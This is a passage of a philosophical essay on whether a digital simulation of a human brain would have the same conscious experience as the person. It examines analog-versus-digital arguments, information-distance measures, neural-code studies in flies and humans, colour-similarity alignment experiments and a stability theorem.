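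Another problem is that premise 2 is about neurons, while premise 3 is about the smallest parts of matter, whose basic magnitudes don't change as a sound gets louder. An electron has the same charge, about −1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, in a quiet room and beside a jet engine. A louder sound changes how many ions cross a membrane in A's ear, and where and when they cross. So even in a brain, loudness has to depend on the number and arrangement of parts whose own charges and masses stay the same. If loudness can depend on arrangement in a brain, we need a reason why it can't also depend on the arrangement of charges in a chip.

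Arvan and Maley pair 5 volts with red, but they make clear that this link between a voltage and a quality is an assumption. Brains give some reason to doubt that any such link is simple. The spikes in A's auditory cortex are much like those in A's visual cortex, yet some accompany sounds and others colours. Arvan and Maley say nobody knows why particular neurons are associated with loudness rather than brightness. If similar magnitudes accompany different qualities in different parts of the brain, magnitude alone can't determine the quality.

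The picture of static has another weakness. Arvan and Maley object that digital representation ignores the underlying physics, but "on" and "off" are themselves digital descriptions of voltages that, as Lerchner stresses, change continuously. A micropsychist should expect all of that variation to have some experiential quality. The computer's experience would then be much more varied than two alternating feelings, though it would still have no obvious connection with the sunset B was describing. That lack of connection is the part of Arvan and Maley's conclusion most worth taking seriously, and it doesn't depend on the experience being like static.

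### Digital parts that count

A digital machine could pass if it worked like the fuel gauge with segments. It could switch on one element for each unit of loudness instead of encoding the loudness in binary, so that six is 00111111, seven is 01111111 and eight is 11111111. The number of elements at 5 volts would then rise with the loudness. This would take far more elements, though they could be of the same ordinary kind. Sixteen binary elements can represent any value from 0 to 65,535, whereas counting that high this way takes 65,535 elements, about 4,096 times as many.

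By Maley's definition, this machine represents loudness in an analog way, even though all its parts are digital. Arvan and Maley could accept this. They say that a digital AI would have to be restructured to become analog, and that nobody watching its behaviour would notice the change. But if they do accept this, their objection to digital computers is to the code, which a designer can choose, and not to on-off circuits as such.

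B may already use such a code in places. A brain simulation doesn't need to store the loudness of a sound as a number, because it simulates the neurons that respond to the sound. A program that models spiking neurons can mark each spike by setting a flag to 1 for one step of a millisecond. The flag for the neuron in the table would then equal 1 during 60 of every 1,000 steps, then 70, then 80. If 1 is stored as 5 volts, the flag's average voltage rises from 0.30 to 0.35 to 0.40. B's simulated membrane voltages are still strings of numerals, so B is partly analog and partly digital, but Arvan and Maley require only that the brain be "at least partially analog".

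They could fairly object that this is luck again, since another computer might store a spike as 0 volts or keep moving the flag to different memory cells. But a designer could prevent both by reserving one cell for each neuron and always using the high voltage for a spike.

### Replies to the argument

The preprint *Non-analogical panpsychism* responds to Arvan and Maley by arguing, following Katz, that whether something is analog depends partly on its user. A being with much sharper senses than ours might perceive humans as non-analog, yet our experience would stay the same. So an outsider's classification of a system as analog or not doesn't settle what the system experiences. The preprint also argues that users construct coherent experiences for themselves, and concludes that future AI might be conscious.

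If the sharper observer notices only that our nerves work in tiny steps, the thought experiment doesn't seem to work against Arvan and Maley. They already allow analog quantities to change in steps, so the observer should still call us analog. The point about users is better. A column of mercury represents temperature only because somebody reads it that way, and it would be strange if A's experience depended on somebody reading A's neurons. But Arvan and Maley can reply that firing rates go up when sounds get louder, whether or not anyone reads them. Saying that B constructs a coherent experience for itself assumes that B is a subject of experience, which is the point in dispute.

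Another reply is that the demand for analog hardware is mere prejudice. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, includes this among the considerations in favour of digital minds, saying it would be "implausibly parochial" if only non-digital materials could support consciousness. That is a reasonable complaint about someone who prefers brains without giving a reason, but Arvan and Maley give one, and it would count against a digital machine built from living cells as much as against silicon. The survey also mentions analog representations as one way an artificial system might come to have experience.

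Campero and colleagues ask whether the brain's analog methods are only its way of doing something a digital machine could also do, or whether being analog matters in itself. Functionalists will usually say that a digital machine could do the same thing. Arvan and Maley draw on micropsychism to argue that being analog matters in itself, but their argument is only as good as their assumption about how small experiences add up.

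### B on analog or brain-like hardware

If their argument is right, changing the hardware could change what B feels without changing anything B does. An engineer could build the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron from a resistor and a capacitor, which obey the same equation. With 10 megohms and 2 nanofarads, τ is 20 milliseconds, as in the earlier example. When the simulated neuron's voltage rises, a real voltage rises with it. This circuit meets Arvan and Maley's condition. A mercury thermometer also meets the condition, so meeting it can't be enough for a coherent experience.

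"Brain-like" hardware can be digital. Daily Nous' *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* puts neuromorphic systems such as Intel's large Hala Point machine in a "Grey Zone" where nobody can yet say whether they could be conscious. Hala Point's digital chips store each neuron's simulated voltage as a string of digits, but they send its spikes as separate messages, and the number of messages can increase with the loudness of a sound. The machine therefore meets Arvan and Maley's standard in one respect and fails it in another, and they give no rule for deciding which respect counts.

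Summers and Arvan also doubt that analog computers would be good enough. Existing ones work with voltage, frequency and phase, but not with most basic properties of matter, such as mass and spin. They suggest that the only analog simulator able to reproduce all our experiences might be "a literal brain". This seems too strict, because the particles in an analog chip also have mass and spin, and nobody has shown that neurons use either property to represent anything.

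Arvan and Maley leave open whether analog silicon could have coherent experience. They say that to find out, we would need to know which physical magnitudes go with which qualities. If the qualities belong to voltages, an analog B could have an experience that rose and fell just as A's does. The experience might still have a different texture, because B's circuits could work at several volts and use electrons in wires, while A's neurons work at thousandths of a volt and use ions in water.

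## Measuring how far the two experiences differ

Özkural suggests measuring any difference between A's and B's experiences by how much information complete physical descriptions of the two share. B's description includes the design of the chips and the simulation program, neither of which is in A's. He thinks this difference is too large to leave experience unaffected, which is one of his reasons for expecting B to have a new kind of experience.

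He measures information because an experience without any couldn't contain pictures or words. That seems right, but he measures the information in a description of the brain, not in the experience, and a complete description of a boulder would also be very long.

### Shared information

The measure comes from algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string of symbols *x* is the length of the shortest computer program that prints *x*. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance* (2009) also defines a conditional version, *K*(*x* | *y*), the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when the computer already has *y*.

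If A and B now stand for the two descriptions, the information they share is

*I*(A : B) = *K*(A) + *K*(B) − *K*(A, B)

where *K*(A, B) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. If the descriptions have nothing in common, that program has to do two separate jobs, and *I* is about zero. If they are identical, one job is enough, and *I* is about *K*(A).

Özkural stops there, but a count of shared bits means little by itself. A billion shared bits would be a lot for two books and almost nothing for two brains. The normalized information distance corrects for length:

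*d*(A, B) = max[*K*(A | B), *K*(B | A)] / max[*K*(A), *K*(B)]

The numerator is the amount of information needed to get from one description to the other, in whichever direction needs more. The distance is close to 0 for identical descriptions and close to 1 for unrelated ones. For long descriptions, it is almost exactly 1 − *I*(A : B) / max(*K*(A), *K*(B)).

No computer can calculate *K* for every string. If a program could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order until it found one with a complexity above a billion bits, and print it. But that program would be far shorter than a billion bits, and by definition no program that short can print such a string. A computer can keep finding shorter programs for a string, but in general it can't tell when it has reached the shortest. *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance* shows that the normalized distance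 can't be approximated even in this one-sided way. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) attributes the difficulty to the aim of including every computable notion of distance as a special case. In practice, people compress files with ordinary software and use the compressed lengths instead.

### An example with assumed numbers

The numbers of bits below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, but they are enough to show what the result depends on. C is another person.

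Suppose it takes 10¹⁸ bits to describe A's connections and chemical concentrations at the level that the program simulates. B holds the same data, and it takes another 10¹² bits to describe the program, the chip design and a short recipe for loading the program onto the chip. Suppose an atom-by-atom description of each system takes 10²⁸ bits, or 100 bits for each of 10²⁶ atoms. For everything that A's brain has in common with C's, we generously assume 10¹⁵ bits.

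| Descriptions compared | Larger *K* | Shared bits | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, simulated level | about 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 0.000001 |
| A and C, simulated level | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 0.999 |
| A and B, every atom | 10²⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A and C, every atom | 10²⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 1 − 10⁻¹³ |

A and B are almost identical or almost unrelated, depending on the level of description. Özkural asks for complete physical descriptions, which suggests describing them at the level of atoms, where the distance is close to its maximum of 1. But the distance between two people is even larger. If a distance near 1 showed that B had a new kind of experience, it would show the same about C.

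The distance between A now and A a second later is also large, though A's view of the tomato has hardly changed. Most of a brain is water, and its molecules collide so often that their old positions soon give no information about where they are.

The problem is that the measure weights a fact by the number of bits needed to state it, so the difference in material, which is what Özkural cares about, hardly affects the result. "Made of living cells" and "made of silicon" are short phrases, and even a full account of how a neuron's chemistry works is short compared with a list of every molecule's position. What people have in common hardly affects the result either. Özkural argues that even if two people's experiences differ a great deal, they must share some basic quality, and that this quality comes from the shared nature of their electrochemical signals. In the table, that shared nature is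 somewhere in the 10¹⁵ bits that make almost no difference.

A small distance also doesn't prove that the two experiences are similar. If someone saves B to a disk and leaves the disk unused, the saved copy's description at the simulated level is as close to A's as the running program's is, yet few people would expect the disk to feel anything.

Özkural could restrict the descriptions to the physical states that make up experience. But, as with type identity, we would first need to know which states those are, and counting the bits would then add little.

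He also considers digital physics, the idea that the universe is fundamentally a huge grid of cells that change according to simple rules. An experience would then be a pattern of cells, and two experiences would be as similar as their patterns. He expects the patterns for A and B to differ considerably. They probably would, but this comparison again uses the finest possible grain, at which even A's own pattern changes from one moment to the next.

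### Neural codes in different individuals

The comparison with C matters whichever measure is used, because a difference between A and B means more if it is larger than the ordinary difference between two people. Özkural believes the ordinary difference may be large. He considers the hypothesis that experience is determined by the neural code, which is how trains of spikes represent things. Codes differ between individuals, so your experience of blue would differ from mine, and your code would be "random" to my brain. He doesn't endorse the hypothesis but says we must take it seriously because it is based on sound neuroscience.

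The research Özkural cites is about blowflies. In *Universality and individuality in a neural code*, Schneidman, Brenner and colleagues begin by asking whether two people looking at the same scene see the same things. They say this seems to be beyond experiment and ask instead whether different observers have the same neural representation of what they see. They don't claim that the code is the basis of experience, although Özkural says they do.

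Researchers recorded from H1, a neuron that responds to horizontal motion and can be identified in every fly. Nine flies watched the same 40 seconds of moving bars 90 times. They divided each recording into 2-millisecond steps, wrote 1 for a spike and 0 for none, and compared the binary "words" this produced.

The flies' neurons fired at average rates ranging from 22 to 63 spikes a second. Someone who knew what was on the screen could reliably tell a typical pair of flies apart using about 30 milliseconds of recording. Yet in every fly, each spike carried about 2.4 bits of information about the motion. In the two flies whose words were compared in detail, spikes stood for motion in one direction and long silences for motion in the other, but the speed, timing and duration of the motion that each word stood for differed between the flies.

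The flies' codes were individual but far from random to one another, which bears directly on Özkural's claim that another individual's code would be random. The researchers could extract an average of 92 bits a second about the motion with each fly's own codebook, and 64 bits a second, about 70 per cent as much, with a single codebook averaged over all nine flies.

Human brains also have a good deal in common. The University of Tübingen's *signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* reports that Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels found that the spatial coding of colour is organized consistently across individuals. They used people's responses to colourless patterns to align their brains, and could then work out which colour one person was seeing from other people's responses to colours. *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*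 (Takeda, Abe and colleagues, 2025) reports common structure in how the same brain areas respond to natural scenes, in both mice and humans. Both results make it less likely that each brain's code for blue has nothing in common with anyone else's, though neither shows that people's neurons use the same patterns of spikes.

The hypothesis about neural codes doesn't favour a new experience for B, because an accurate simulation of A reproduces A's code, with all its peculiarities. If the code alone determined experience, B would have exactly A's blue, and C would not. To explain a difference between A and B, Özkural has to add something that the code leaves out, such as chemistry. He does suggest that a device which copied all the electrical signals might still miss part of the experience because it left out the chemistry.

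### Matching colours without labels

One can ask each person how similar their own experiences are to one another, then compare the patterns of their answers rather than their brains. Suppose I rate red and orange as 2 units apart, orange and green as 5, and red and green as 6. You rate three colours that I know only as *p*, *q* and *r*, and put *p* and *q* 5 apart, *q* and *r* 2, and *p* and *r* 6. The ratings match only if *q* is orange, *r* is red and *p* is green. But if red and orange had both been 5 units from green, I could have swapped them without worsening the fit. Whether relations alone can identify a colour therefore depends on how asymmetric the whole pattern is.

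Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tried this with 93 colours. They collected judgements online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind, and checked those reports with a version of the standard Ishihara test. The colours form 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Nobody judged more than 162 of these, so the researchers pooled people into groups of 128 and estimated a table of distances for each group.

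To match two groups, they used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. If *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* in one group, and *D′*ₖₗ the distance between colours *k* and *l* in the other, the basic method looks for the weights Γ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D′*ₖₗ)² · Γᵢₖ · Γⱼₗ

Γᵢₖ is the weight given to pairing *i* with *k*. The sum is small when pairs of colours that are close together in one group are matched with pairs equally close in the other. The computer matches the colours without using their names, which the researchers look at only afterwards to see how often it paired a colour with itself. They repeated the comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

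| Groups compared | Right colour ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The figures in the third row are probably low because reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people and far apart for others. They also show that the method can detect a difference. In one typical comparison between the two populations, the distances still had a correlation of 0.66, so a cruder test might have suggested that the experiences had much the same structure.

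The high figures are evidence against a simple shuffling of colours between typical groups, since swapping red and green would normally change the distances. They don't rule out a shuffling in any one person, because pooling 128 people would hide a few exceptions. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person. They also warn that the judgements may partly reflect what people know about colours instead of how colours look to them.

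Even a perfect match would not show that the two experiences have the same texture, because different qualities could stand in the same relations. Kawakita and colleagues therefore treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences.

In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, the web-page codes for the same 93 colours and asked it to rate their similarity. Its ratings matched those of people with typical colour vision for 91.4 per cent of the colours, compared with 11.8 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. The higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4 is more like people than people are like one another, because the researchers compared it with the average of all their typical participants,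 which is less noisy than the groups of 128. GPT-4 produced a human-like structure from text, without being shown any colours, but the researchers do not claim that it has human colour experience.

Because B is functionally equivalent to A, it would do at least as well as GPT-4, whatever its experience of red is like, if it has one. The test could still catch a poor simulation. If B placed crimson next to turquoise, we would know that the program had lost part of A's organization.

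Texture might be only the relations that nobody has measured yet. Kawakita and colleagues suggest adding comparisons across the senses, such as how much a musical note resembles a colour, because measuring more relations identifies an experience more precisely. If enough relations completely determined every quality, no texture would remain after a full match, and B would have A's red provided that it had any experience. But the experiments can't establish that relations determine every quality, because they measure only relations.

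### A limit on the difference

Kanai and Ma approach the size of the difference from another direction. Their exact theorem applies only to a machine that realizes A's organization perfectly, and no real machine would. They therefore add a version for near matches. In words instead of their symbols, it is

difference in experience ≤ *L* × difference in organization

Here *L* is a fixed positive number. If *L* is 2 and the organizations differ by 0.001, the experiences differ by at most 0.002. If *L* is 1,000, the same 0.001 difference allows the experiences to differ by as much as 1, which is the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1, so no difference is ruled out.

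Nobody knows what *L* is, or whether it exists. Kanai and Ma assume it does. They call this assumption stability, and their whole proof is a statement that the result follows immediately from it. They don't settle on a way to measure either difference. They list several things that a measure of difference in organization might combine, including how a system moves between states and how it responds to interventions. They say only that the theorem applies where a measure of difference in experience is meaningful.

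Stability is also disputed. Under integrated information theory, strengthening a connection very slightly can end one complex and begin another. An arbitrarily small change in organization can therefore produce a large change in experience, so no value of *L* can limit the effect. Godfrey-Smith thinks experience might change a little at first and then a lot as chips replace neurons. If the change were steep enough, stability could still hold, but only with an *L* too large for the limit to be useful.

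Kanai and Ma reply in advance that if tiny physical differences can cause large differences in experience, the measure of organization must include those physical details. A measure that covers only what the program simulates places B close to A, but *L* may then be enormous. Including molecules may rescue the theorem by making *L* modest, but it places B far from A. The result therefore depends on the level at which organization is measured, as the distance in bits did.

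Researchers might estimate *L* for people by changing a brain slightly, with a small dose of a drug or a night of poor sleep, and asking how much the person's experience changed. But Kanai and Ma define stability for a given class of systems, and an *L* that holds among living brains may not hold for a class that also includes computers. To extend the estimate to B, researchers would need at least one reliable measurement of how far a computer's experience differs from a brain's.
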